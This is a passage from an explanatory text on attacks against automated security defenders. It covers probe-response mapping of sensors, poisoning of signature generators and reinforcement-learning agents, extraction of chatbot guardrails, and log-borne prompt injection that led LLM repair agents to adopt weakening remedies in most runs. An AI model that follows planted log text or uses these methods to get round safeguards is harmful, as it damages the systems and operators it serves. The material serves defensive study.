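At the same conference, Shinoda, Ikai and Itoh reported locating sensors in several working networks, in *Vulnerabilities of Passive Internet Threat Monitors*. One network published an hourly graph of its five most common packet types. The team read its conference papers, handouts and web pages, and concluded that at least one sensor was probably in one of four small blocks of addresses. They picked a packet type whose line on the graph was low and steady, and sent a batch of those packets to one block each hour. Four hours later the graph had a spike, and its timing showed which block held the sensor.

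The network also published a table of activity by port, which the team used to find the sensor's exact address among the 1,024 in the block. They then found the same address a second way, by keeping only the addresses that answered a ping but refused ordinary connections. That left 227, and dropping those whose names suggested an everyday purpose left two. The team sent a few more packets to determine which of the two was the sensor.

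Bethencourt and colleagues thought a network could probably publish "top ten" lists safely if it took some care. Shinoda and colleagues located sensors using a top-five graph, but they started with four candidate address blocks rather than the whole internet. It is therefore hard to judge how much a report reveals without knowing what the attacker already knows. A company's job adverts and conference talks, for example, may show which security products it uses.

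In 2016 Vasilomanolakis, Stahn and colleagues tested the attack at full scale, probing the whole internet to map two live sensor networks (*On Probe-Response Attacks in Collaborative Intrusion Detection Systems*). They found every sensor of TraCINg, which their own institute ran, in under 19 hours at 32 Mbit/s. They also found 1,932 sensors of DShield, the Storm Center's network, in about 35 hours at less than half that speed. DShield had claimed 500,000 sensors ten years earlier, and its staff confirmed that many were behind firewalls, where the probes could not reach them. So the attack works in practice, but the simulations overstate how much of a real network it reveals. The probes also made port 1337, which the team had used as a marker, the most attacked port in DShield's public statistics.

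### Ten tests to find a threshold

All these attackers wanted to know where the sensors were. Shmatikov and Wang (2007), in *Security Against Probe-Response Attacks in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, distinguish this goal from learning what a known target can detect. For example, a bank's addresses are public, so the attacker instead wants to know how the bank detects a particular attack and which product and version it runs. In both cases, they note, the attacker wants the probe to be detected.

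An attacker can easily learn a rate limit by probing. Suppose Marlow's web shop blocks any address that reaches 300 requests in a minute, and the attacker knows only that the threshold is a whole number between 1 and 1,024. The attacker sends 512 requests in one minute and gets blocked, so the threshold is 512 or lower. Next the attacker sends 256 and isn't blocked, so the threshold is between 257 and 512. A test at 384 gets blocked, which narrows the range to between 257 and 384. Seven more tests, at 320, 288, 304, 296, 300, 298 and 299, leave only 300.

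Each test halves the number of possible values, so the number of tests needed is

log₂ 1,024 = 10

Doubling the range to 2,048 would add only one test.

The search above triggers five blocks, with two tests still to run after the last of them. If Marlow blocks addresses for 24 hours, the attacker needs either six addresses or several days. But the attacker can trigger fewer blocks by running more tests. Going up in steps of 32 leads to the first block at 320, and then going up one at a time from 289 leads to the second at 300, for a total of 22 tests and two blocks. An attacker with a single address could start at 1 and count up, which takes five hours and triggers one block. Long blocks therefore slow down this kind of mapping but don't prevent it.

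### When the threshold moves

A natural countermeasure is to make the threshold random. Suppose Marlow draws a new one every minute, with each whole number from 201 to 400 equally likely. A test now shows only whether that minute's threshold was above or below the number of requests sent, and a new threshold applies the next minute.

This hurts an attacker who wants to stay just below the limit, such as a rival who is copying Marlow's whole price list. With a fixed threshold of 300, the rival could send 299 requests a minute for as long as they liked. With the random one, the same rate has a 99 in 200 chance of a block each minute, so the chance of lasting ten minutes is

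(101 / 200)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Even at 210 requests a minute, the rival has only about a 5% chance of lasting an hour. The only safe rate is 200, a third slower than before.

A random threshold does almost nothing to stop an attacker who wants to trigger the block. Someone on the guest wifi at a dealer's shop who wants Marlow to cut the dealer off can be certain of it by sending 400 requests in a minute. If they haven't run any tests, they can send 1,024, which is only about 17 a second. The random threshold makes this attacker send at most 100 extra requests if they know the range, and hiding the range adds a few hundred more.

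Randomness can also harm innocent users. A dealer's stock-checking program that makes 250 requests a minute would never reach a fixed threshold of 300, but a random one gives it a one in four chance of being blocked each minute. Marlow's support staff will struggle to reproduce the fault. The company could make the system more predictable by drawing a new threshold only once a day, but then an attacker could again find the threshold with the ten-test search and use it until midnight.

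### What a provoking attacker needs to know

An attacker who can overshoot the threshold for a response still has to learn which evidence triggers which action, whom the action affects, and how long it lasts.

An attacker can learn whether a burst of requests leads to a block, since the defender might only slow the sender down or show a puzzle. Probing can also reveal what the defender blocks. Marlow might block a single address, the customer account or a whole range of addresses, and these have very different victims. The duration of the response determines how often the attacker has to trigger it. At Marlow, five failed logins lock an account for 30 minutes, so keeping an employee out all day takes 5 × 48 = 240 failed logins. An address block lasts 24 hours, so one burst a day is enough.

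An attacker can learn all of this by triggering the responses against themselves. They can open a customer account, get it locked and time the lock, or get blocked on a café's network and see if a friend there loses access too. An attacker who later forges someone else's address won't see the reply, which was a handicap for the attackers in the censorship experiments. Testing on their own address first makes up for much of this, as long as the defender treats everyone alike. If Marlow uses a common product with its default settings, the attacker may be able to test another copy without touching Marlow's network.

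A provoking attacker therefore needs much less information than an evading one. It takes ten yes-or-no answers to find Marlow's threshold, but perhaps three or four to learn that a burst of requests triggers a day-long block on one address. Most research on probing, including the countermeasures it proposes, concerns attackers who want to hide.

### Learned and language-model defenders

Even if a defender learned its behaviour and has no hand-written threshold to find, an attacker can record how it reacts to different inputs and train a copy that reacts the same way. Researchers call this model extraction, and recent work applies it to the filters that guard chatbots.

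Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, copied the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only their visible answers. They trained a small open model to imitate each filter, looked for inputs where the copy and the original disagreed most, generated variations of those inputs, and retrained the copy. They report that the copies matched the original rules more than 92% of the time and that the queries cost less than $85.

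That figure makes the copies look better than they are. It comes from multiple-choice questions about ethics, which a model with conventional values might answer well without having copied anything. The copies were much worse at the filter's actual job. On prompts written to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, one automated scorer rated the original's answers at an average toxicity of 0.025 and the copy's at 0.201. So $85 bought a rough copy, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to set off the filter, but slipping past it requires knowing exactly where its limits lie.

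Language-model agents can reveal their checks when they explain why they refused a request. *ConArtist* (2026), an automated tool for testing agents that operate computers, extracts the reasons from an agent's refusals, such as a missing file, a permission the agent lacks or an instruction that looked suspicious, and uses them to choose its next attempt. *LoopTrap* (2026), which studies planted text that keeps an agent working long after it should have stopped, builds a profile of an agent in eight runs. It gives the agent four trivial tasks, each once with planted text and once without, and measures how much longer the agent takes with the text. The attacker can then reuse the profile in every later attack on the same agent.

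Attackers can use reinforcement-learning defenders for practice. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes training attackers by trial and reward against defenders that had already finished learning, in a simulated company network. The defenders then trained against the new attackers in order to improve. A criminal who obtained a copy of a defender could use the first step alone to train an attacker against it.

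None of these experiments mapped a defender on a company's live network, where any probe could get the attacker blocked and the attacker cannot restart at will. They make it plausible that someone could map a learned defender with little effort, but no one has measured how many probes it would take.

### Giving less away, and what it costs

A firewall that ignores unwanted packets reveals less than one that answers with an error, because silence could also mean that the machine is switched off. But an attacker who could reach the shop a minute ago and now cannot will guess that they have been blocked, as a customer would. Silence is better at hiding which rule caused the block. It also misleads legitimate users. A dealer whom Marlow blocks silently will probably blame their internet provider. Similarly, if the login page answers "wrong password" while an account is locked, an employee with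 the right password will reset it, perhaps several times, and still not get in.

**Delay.** Bethencourt and colleagues suggested publishing reports late, so that the attacker must either wait between rounds or send many more probes without feedback. With a one-day delay, the ten-test search takes ten days instead of ten minutes. An attacker with 31 addresses can finish in two days by testing 31 rates at once, which narrows 1,024 values to 32, and then testing the remaining values the same way the next day. A delay also makes the reports less useful as warnings. Delaying the block itself is harder to justify, because the attack continues in the meantime. Such a delay might be acceptable against Marlow's price-list copier, who does little harm in an hour, but not against a worm.

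Bethencourt and colleagues found that almost any useful field can carry a label, so leaving out sensitive fields is not an easy fix. Scrambling a field with a public formula fails because the attacker knows what they sent and can scramble it the same way. The researchers also considered Bloom filters, compact records used to check whether an address is in a set, which sometimes match addresses that aren't. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, probing every address gives about two million false matches. Probing those again leaves about two thousand, a third round leaves about two, and a fourth probably leaves none.

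Publishing only a random fifth of events is a better defense against probing. An attacker who wants to find 99% of the sensors must then send 20 probes to each address instead of one, while the reports would still show a large worm outbreak.

The same choice arises with the reasons a defender gives for its decisions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that use a model's explanations and confidence scores to copy it more faithfully, which is a good reason not to show them to strangers. But *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) deals with cases such as refused loans and insurance claims, where the applicant must get a faithful explanation even though it could help someone copy the model. A dealer whom Marlow has cut off also deserves an explanation, but Marlow can give it by phone to a customer it recognises.

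A language-model defender varies its responses even if nobody designs it to. After each detection, the model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) chooses among firewall rules, password changes, isolation and decoys, and its choice varies. Ennaji and colleagues add variation deliberately by slightly altering the traffic features that an attacker seems to be exploiting, and report that this misleads attackers without reducing detection. However, attackers can adapt to some alterations. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), some attackers paraphrase a protected model's answers before training on them.

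Varying the defender's responses at random does little to stop an attacker from provoking it. If the defender isolates a machine in only one of every three identical cases, the attacker needs three tries on average to get a machine isolated. The variation also means that the operator can no longer predict what the defender will do, and that past test results are a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

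**Sharing only what many have seen.** Shmatikov and Wang designed a network whose members share an alert widely only if many of them have seen the same attack. In their simulation of 500 members, an attacker who secretly controlled half of them had only a 7.5% chance of seeing the response to a probe of a single target. With the settings they chose, alerts spread widely only once an attack had hit about 30% of members. The network therefore doesn't spread warnings widely about small, careful attacks, which they argue is unavoidable in any decentralised design. Unlike most of these measures, theirs also hinders provocation, because false evidence planted at one organisation would not spread far.

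Mapping the sensors can itself be detected. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks tend to hit the same sensors repeatedly, while a mapper has to touch many sensors a few times each. They therefore divided the number of alerts by the number of sensors reporting them, and published a smaller share of events as this ratio fell. In simulation, this reduced the share of sensors the attacker found from 100% to 31%, but it also withheld 62% of the events from readers.

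In a follow-up, *Defending Against Probe-Response Attacks*, Vasilomanolakis, Sharief and Mühlhäuser swapped values such as port numbers between entries whenever they detected probing. The simulated attacker then found only about 100 of 500,000 sensors. The totals for each port, which are what most readers want, stay correct. But an entry no longer shows which address attacked which port, so a subscriber who builds firewall rules from individual entries would get some rules wrong.

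Newer methods try to learn about the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) investigates whether a decoy system can tell which language model and surrounding software an AI attacker runs on from the traces it leaves. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) reverses response mapping by training the defender to predict the attacker's next move from what it observes on the network. The paper reports high accuracy, but only in simulation.

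A countermeasure that switches on when it detects probing is itself an automated response, so an attacker may be able to trigger it. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues warn that an attacker could set off the sampling deliberately to deprive legitimate readers of data. An operator who adds such a measure should give it a row in the table, listing the probes as the evidence and anyone who can send them as the author of that evidence.

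## Defenders that learn from traffic can be taught to block the wrong things

People wrote every rule in Marlow's table, so an attacker could trigger the rules but not change them. Other defenders generate rules from the traffic they observe, or learn by trial and reward when to act. An attacker who supplies part of that traffic can influence what the defender learns, and may get it to block things that no staff member would have chosen to block.

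### How a program writes a blocking rule

In the early 2000s, worms spread faster than analysts could write rules against them, so researchers built signature generators. These programs collect suspicious traffic, look for content the samples share and turn it into a blocking rule, or signature. *Honeycomb* (2003) took its samples from honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to contact, and searched the samples for long shared strings. In early tests it produced full signatures for the worms Slammer and Code Red II.

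Polymorphic worms made this harder by scrambling most of their content in each new copy. They cannot scramble everything, because the few bytes that exploit the flaw in the victim's software have to stay the same. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, looks for those bytes in four steps:

1. A rough filter sorts traffic into a suspicious pool and a normal pool. It might count as suspicious anything sent to a honeypot, or anything from an address that has scanned for open ports.
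2. The generator lists the short strings, called tokens, that recur in the suspicious pool.
3. It combines tokens into a signature. The simplest kind blocks any request that contains every token on the list. A Bayes signature instead gives each token a score, which is higher the more common the token is in the suspicious pool compared with the normal one, and blocks any request whose total exceeds a threshold.
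4. It uses the normal pool to estimate how much legitimate traffic the signature would block, and adjusts or rejects it if the answer is too much.

Anyone can add to the suspicious pool by sending something suspicious. Some attackers can add to the normal pool too.

### The allergy attack

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make a signature generator cut off the network it protects. *Paper 4* (2007), a reader's blog notes on their work, attributes the weakness to many generators' use of one method to detect an attack and a different one to write the signature. For example, a generator might flag traffic as suspicious because of its destination, then write a rule based on its contents.

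Suppose Marlow runs a honeypot and a generator, and its dealers use an ordering program that puts the same line of text in every request. An attacker sends forty requests containing that line to the honeypot. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact the honeypot, so the generator correctly treats all forty as suspicious. It writes a rule against the line they share, and Marlow's firewall starts refusing every dealer's order.

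The attacker doesn't need a foothold in the network or a forged address. Requiring a completed handshake protects Marlow's payment provider from forged packets, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't mind revealing an address. They only have to find the honeypot and know what a legitimate order looks like, as any dealer does. The damage is also wider than from a forged packet, because the rule blocks a type of request no matter who sends it.

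### Checking new rules against normal traffic

Some researchers blamed the attack on generators that skipped the fourth step. Marlow's store of normal traffic would contain thousands of dealers' orders, so a check against it would reject the rule at once.

A year later the same two researchers argued that the problem was more fundamental and presented two more attacks. These get past such a check if normal traffic has certain characteristics, as real traffic commonly does. In experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, another research generator, these attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

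An attacker could defeat Marlow's check in two ways. The first works because traffic changes. If Marlow launches its spring catalogue on Monday, the addresses of the new pages won't be in the stored traffic the Friday before, so an attacker who guesses them from last year's pattern can get them blocked in advance. The second works because most sites have many rarely used pages. If Marlow accepts any rule that matches less than 0.1% of the stored traffic, an attacker can target fifty uncommon types of request, each just under the limit. Every rule would pass, and together they would block almost 5% of the traffic.

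Keeping the store of normal traffic up to date would help with the new catalogue but gives attackers another opening. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song examined attacks on Polygraph, which they had built themselves. They note that an attacker may be able to slip samples resembling a planned worm into the store, so that a correct signature would appear to block legitimate traffic. To prevent this, Polygraph used traffic recorded well before the flaw a worm exploits became known, but old traffic lacks whatever has become common since. A patient attacker can also defeat an old store by planting arbitrary strings in it first and building a worm around them later.

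### Misleading the generator with real attacks

The allergy attack depends on getting harmless content into the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues showed that an attacker can mislead a generator even if every sample in that pool is a genuine worm. The attacker adds strings that the exploit doesn't need but that the generator may mistake for part of it.

Some versions of this only help the worm to spread. Suppose each copy includes each of 400 extra strings with a probability of 0.995. After the generator has collected 100 copies, the average number of extra strings found in all of them is

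400 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 242

A signature that requires every shared string now requires these 242 as well, and the chance that the next copy contains them all is

0.995²⁴² ≈ 0.30

So about 70% of new copies get through. Hamsa let through only 5% under the same conditions, because it stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false positives. Newsome and colleagues also modelled a worm that stops including one of its extra strings each time a new signature appears. It infected 330,000 of a million vulnerable machines before Polygraph had a working signature, compared with 4,990 for the same worm without the trick.

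A different version, aimed at Bayes signatures, can produce an induced response. The attacker picks a type of legitimate request that always contains the same ten strings, each of them found in 5% of normal traffic, and puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each string then turns up in 30% of the suspicious pool, so the generator treats it as six times as common in attacks as in normal traffic. But the legitimate request contains all ten strings, while any one copy of the worm has only three. The other seven multiply the legitimate request's score by

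6⁷ ≈ 280,000

The worm also gets a score for its exploit bytes, which the legitimate request lacks. But the legitimate request still gets a higher total worm score than the worm unless those bytes appear in fewer than one in 280,000 normal requests.

No threshold can then separate the two. If the operator tolerates few false positives, Polygraph sets the threshold so high that every copy of the worm gets through. If the operator tolerates more, Polygraph catches the worm but also blocks that type of request, which Newsome and colleagues describe as a very targeted denial of service. The attacker cannot see the normal pool and has to guess how common the ten strings are, but by their calculations the attack works even if the guess is well off. Unlike an allergy attack, it requires a working exploit.

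Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), made the attack easier by having each copy of the worm send a decoy message alongside the real one. Both arrive from the same machine at about the same time, so a honeypot stores both as suspicious. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, but they assumed the noise was accidental. One carefully made decoy per copy, which makes the pool 50% noise, ruined the Bayes signature in at least 90% of runs.

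The decoys worked by making the signature count the same thing several times. The team chose strings that occurred in about 12% of normal web requests, such as the name and version of a browser, and cut them into overlapping pieces. A Bayes signature treats each piece as separate evidence, even though every request from that browser contains all of them. A 14-character name yields six pieces of nine characters, so the signature counted one browser six times. In the best run with one decoy per copy, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of normal requests, and the next higher threshold they tried missed every copy.

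Polygraph can write three types of signature, and defeating all of them at once was harder. With one decoy per copy, the attack defeated all three in 44% of runs using one pair of strings and 20% using another. With two decoys, the rates were 62% and 85%. The team tested their own reimplementation of Polygraph on web requests recorded at an academic network in 2004, so these figures apply to the method rather than to any product.

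Filtering out the decoys is difficult. Perdisci and colleagues found around 300 suitable strings in 5,000 requests, and an attacker can cut them up in many ways and switch between them every few minutes. A filter broad enough to catch them all might also remove strings that a useful signature needs. Letting each byte count towards only one token would stop the double counting, but an attacker could still use several strings that don't overlap.

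Both teams thought that generators should examine what traffic does to the software that receives it. A monitored copy of the vulnerable server can show which bytes cause the compromise, and strings added as bait don't contribute to it. This would also protect Marlow's dealers, because their line of text doesn't compromise any software. But monitoring slows the server considerably, and somebody has to run a monitored copy of each program that needs protection.

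### Antivirus rules that match harmless files

An attacker can exploit a bad rule that a defender already has, without teaching it a new one. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) altered known malware piece by piece and noted when each of five virus scanners stopped recognising it. An attacker can do this response mapping on their own copy of the product, so the victim sees no probes. The researchers then inserted the bytes that detection depended on into harmless programs. The scanners reported 68% of these programs as malware, with individual rates from 23% to 95%. Many signatures evidently matched a few bytes without checking whether they were part of anything dangerous.

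An outsider can exploit this without being able to write files on the victim's computer, because many programs save text from strangers, such as the usernames that Linux logs from failed logins. Wressnegger and colleagues showed that an attacker who had been guessing passwords could finish by entering a username that contained a malware signature. If the operator has set the scanner to delete or quarantine infected files, it removes the log and with it the record of the guessing. It may also disable tools that read the log in order to block password guessers. (The same username field could carry instructions to a language-model agent.)

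They demonstrated the idea on two other kinds of file. The mail program Thunderbird kept a user's messages together in one file, so a single email with a hidden signature could make the scanner quarantine the whole inbox. Chrome stored cookie names as plain text, so a website could set a cookie that made the scanner block the cookie file. The user then had to log in to other sites again, which gave an attacker a chance to interfere with the login.

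Using several security vendors often improves detection, but it also makes this attack easier. Only about 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so a message could pass one vendor's scanner at the mail gateway and set off another's on the desktop.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2014. Somebody put the signature of an old DOS virus into the Bitcoin blockchain, the public transaction record that users keep on their own computers, and Microsoft's scanner removed the file containing it. It is unclear who did this or whether they meant it as an attack.

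The row in Marlow's table about malware signatures is therefore too narrow. It lists anyone who can get a file onto the computer, but a stranger who can add one line to an existing file may also be able to trigger a signature. The researchers suggest storing each sender's content separately, as Apple's mail program did, so that a scanner removes only the offending message. That is impractical for a login log, so Marlow could instead stop the scanner from quarantining its logs, or tie each signature to the type of file in which the malware occurs.

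### What a reinforcement-learning agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues trained agents to defend a network of 32 nodes and 48 links against an attacker that entered at three nodes and spread towards a critical server.

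The state was a list of 80 ones and zeros showing whether each node was compromised and whether each link was on. The agent had 68 possible actions. It could isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, move the critical server in one of three ways, or do nothing. Its reward depended on whether the server was safe, any penalty for moving it, how many nodes could still reach it, and how many the attacker had compromised. Without interference, the agents learned to protect the server while isolating as few compromised nodes as possible.

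One of the two learning methods that Han and colleagues used estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A false reward therefore changes the agent's opinion of the action it has just taken, and a false state can change both the reward and the value of what comes next.

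A smaller example shows how an attacker can change the agent's choice. Suppose an alert about Marlow's warehouse terminal is genuine one time in ten. Isolating the terminal loses 4 points in missed orders whether or not the alert is genuine. Waiting loses nothing if the alert is false and 20 points if it is genuine. Ignoring later steps, waiting loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and isolating loses 4, so a properly trained agent waits.

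**Corrupted training** changes these averages. If the attacker flips the sign of a share *f* of the rewards for isolating, from −4 to +4, the average reward for isolating becomes

−4 × (1 − f) + 4 × f = −4 + 8f

This exceeds −2 once *f* is above a quarter. If the agent tries isolation in one practice round out of ten, the attacker needs to flip slightly more than 2.5% of all the agent's rewards. The agent will then isolate the terminal at every such alert, needlessly nine times out of ten, and will keep doing so after the attacker has left.

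**False observations** mislead the agent without changing its training. The agent has correctly learned to isolate the terminal if the chance of infection is above 4/20, or 20%. The attacker forges a second sign of infection, and in the agent's experience two signs together have meant a real infection half the time. Waiting now appears to lose 10 points on average, so the agent isolates a healthy terminal. Its behaviour returns to normal when the forgery stops, and anyone who inspects the policy afterwards will find no fault in it.

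An operator can prevent most corruption after deployment by switching off further learning, but the agent then won't adapt to new attacks. Switching off learning also doesn't protect the agent against false observations.

### How much an attacker has to falsify

Han and colleagues studied how an attacker could corrupt an agent's training. They assumed that the agent would keep learning after deployment, and let the attacker tamper with its experiences in two ways.

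In one attack, the attacker flipped the signs of a small share of rewards, such as 5%. From each batch of experiences, the attacker picked the reward to which the agent's prediction error was most sensitive, provided that flipping it would increase the error. The attack slowed the agent's learning but didn't stop it from finding the best actions. The Marlow example has a more lasting effect because it always flips rewards for the same action, whereas an attack that aims for the largest error may spread its flips over many actions.

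In the other attack, the attacker falsified the readings for two of the 32 nodes after each step, making one clean node appear compromised and one compromised node appear clean. The attacker chose the pair that made the agent's preferred next action look as unattractive as possible. Attacks on training could lead the agents to make wrong decisions that risked losing the server or preserving far fewer nodes. Han and colleagues also found that stopping the agent from taking a particular action was more effective than tricking it into taking one. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make the defender leave a machine alone than to make it isolate a specific machine, at least in this network.

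The two attacks require different access. To flip rewards directly, an attacker must be able to write to the agent's training data, and to choose the best rewards to flip, the attacker must also know the model's internal values. Someone with that much access could probably do more harm in simpler ways. Han and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see the model.

False readings are more realistic. An attacker who controls a machine may be able to make it report that it is healthy. Making a healthy machine look compromised might not require a foothold if the detector relies on evidence the attacker can write. Because the agent's reward depends partly on how many nodes appear compromised, an attacker can use false readings to corrupt the reward without access to the training data.

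These results are a poor guide to how many readings an attacker would have to falsify on a real network. In the simulation, both sides knew the complete layout, and before the attack the detector caught 90% of compromises with no false alarms. Real attackers seldom know the layout so well, which makes the attack harder, but real detectors often raise false alarms, which makes forged ones harder to spot. Training with a detector that raises no false alarms also gives an agent no incentive to learn to doubt an alarm.

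Han and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the agent practises on manipulated examples, and thought it showed great potential. They left most work on defences for later.

### Two policies that check each other

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) propose C-MADF, a defender designed to handle manipulated telemetry. They assume the attacker already has a foothold and can suppress, delay, replay or invent telemetry from some sources and poison part of the historical logs. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the defender itself and that at least one telemetry source stays trustworthy.

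The system first learns a model of cause and effect from past telemetry, such as which program activity normally comes before heavy network traffic. Heavy traffic without that activity then looks inconsistent. The system turns this model into a map of permitted steps, which requires the agent to gather evidence after an alert before it takes a countermeasure.

Two policies then evaluate the same permitted actions. The "blue" policy earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, and the "red" one for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify. (Despite its name, the red policy doesn't play the attacker.) The system asks a person to decide if the two policies disagree too much, or if a combined score for the clarity of its explanation, its experience of similar situations and its confidence falls too low.

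Zhang and colleagues compared the system with three recent detection methods on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attack and normal traffic from internet-connected devices. They also tested the system with one part of its design removed at a time.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the three other methods | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
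| C-MADF without the red policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the blue policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The drop in false positives is large, but the table reports accuracy on recorded data that nobody had manipulated, so it doesn't measure resistance to the attack the system was designed for. In the last row, the blue policy is removed, leaving only the cautious one, which flags many more harmless cases. According to the paper, this result shows that the blue policy keeps the system sensitive to attacks, yet the system detected slightly more attacks without it.

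The reported precision of 99.7%, the share of flagged cases that were real attacks, also depends on the mix of data. The published rates imply about six attack samples for every harmless one. At Marlow, which might see a thousand harmless events for every attack, the same detection rates would produce about 18 false alarms for every correct one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that manipulation can raise the rate of unjustified responses by no more than the total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between ordinary and manipulated telemetry. That distance is never larger than the share of observations the attacker changes, so an attacker who changes 1% of them can raise a false-positive rate of 1.8% to 2.8% at most. This is reassuring about the average but much less so about a particular server, because 1% of a day's observations could include every reading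 that decides whether Marlow's order system stays connected.

Requiring several stages of evidence helps most if the evidence comes from different places. An attacker who controls one machine might forge all the evidence from it, but would find it harder to forge matching records on a switch and a login server. The two policies are less independent than their opposing goals suggest, since both read the same telemetry and have the same network architecture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies could share blind spots and suggest using a different kind of model for each.

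They also acknowledge that poisoned history could damage the causal model and that its resistance to sustained poisoning needs more study. As a safeguard, they propose relearning the model daily or weekly, testing each new version on known attacks and known harmless traffic, and keeping the old one if the new one does worse. Like the check on new signatures, this can only catch mistakes that show up in the traffic someone chose to store.

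## Language-model agents that read logs and act

An attacker has to supply samples with the right strings in the right proportions to mislead a signature generator, but can mislead a language-model agent with a single sentence. The agent reads log entries as text and may act on their apparent meaning. The attacker needs a good idea of what a plausible log entry looks like, but doesn't need access to the agent's training data.

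### Strangers write part of the log

Strangers can fill in other log fields besides the username from a failed login. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server typically logs the page requested, the page the visitor supposedly came from and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software can put any text in all three.

Attackers can most easily get text into logs by causing errors, because the log entry for an error often repeats the input that caused it. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that any user whose input causes an error can therefore write to a company's cloud logs.

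Researchers had already studied text that attackers plant on web pages in the hope that a model will retrieve it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, argue that logs pose a worse problem. Security logs are designed to record what attackers do, so a model that reads them also reads text the attackers wrote. A single request can contain both an attack and a benign explanation for it.

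Decoys make this worse, even though they normally provide unusually clean evidence. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy storage folder in the cloud. An intruder who can upload files to the decoy can choose their names, which the cloud provider correctly records and passes on for the agent to read.

Each row so far in Marlow's table connects one action to one trigger, such as five failed logins. An agent with permission to take all of those actions has no fixed trigger for any of them, so text in a single field that strangers can write to might trigger any action in the table.

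### A false diagnosis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in websites. These agents handle reliability rather than security, but they work much like an automated defender. An alert starts the agent, which reads logs and measurements and then proposes or carries out a repair.

The attack has four stages:

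1. The attacker examines the public website to learn what software it runs and which requests it accepts.
2. The attacker writes a short text that gives a false cause for some errors and a remedy that would weaken the system. An automated tool then sends requests that are likely to fail, with this text in the fields a visitor can change. The application logs some of the failures, including the text.
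3. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, this took more than 100 errors in a minute.
4. The agent finds the false diagnosis in the logs and adopts the remedy, and the attacker exploits the weakness it creates.

The agent's task is to find a cause and a remedy, and the text supplies both, so the agent can follow it without abandoning the task. The attacker also produced real errors, so the explanation seems to fit. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking because the agent takes a shortcut, planted by the attacker, that looks like success.

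The experiments covered three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times. A run counted as a success for the attacker if another language model judged that the agent's remedy matched the planted one. The team checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

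The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs. It succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84% of runs), than against GPT-4o (96%). When GPT-4.1 was combined with Flash, an agent design that supervises its own workflow and learns from past failures, the attack still succeeded in 37 of 45 runs (82.2%).

The paper's failure counts don't quite match its success rates. The success rates were 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel site. Over 60 runs each, these rates imply 2, 5 and 11 failures, or 18 in total, but the chart that explains the failures lists 20, with 13 at the hotel site. The rates broken down by model, agent design and remedy also imply 18, so the chart is probably wrong. If the chart is right, the success rate falls to 78% for the hotel site and 89% overall, which changes none of the conclusions.

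An attack can succeed with few planted entries, because the agent only has to read one. The shop was nearly as easy to attack as the social network, even though every 100 requests left about 6 planted entries in its telemetry, compared with about 75 in the social network's. The hotel site's telemetry had about 22, but the site was harder to attack because the only planted text it recorded was in web addresses, where the standard encoding garbled it. Logging fewer fields is therefore unlikely to protect an operator much on its own.

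Ordinary prompt injection never succeeded in the team's tests. They attached ten well-known phrasings, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions and requests to play a character without ethical limits, to the same harmful remedy, and tried each three times against the configuration they considered easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in most of the others. With only about 30 runs in one configuration, the true success rate could be as high as roughly 10%, but that would still be far below the false diagnosis's success rate.

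The attacker doesn't have to wait for an alert either, because some agents inspect a system on a schedule and the attacker can leave text for the next inspection. This worked in 11 of 15 runs against the Flash agent with GPT-4.1.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the explanation. Details like this could also help persuade a human reviewer.

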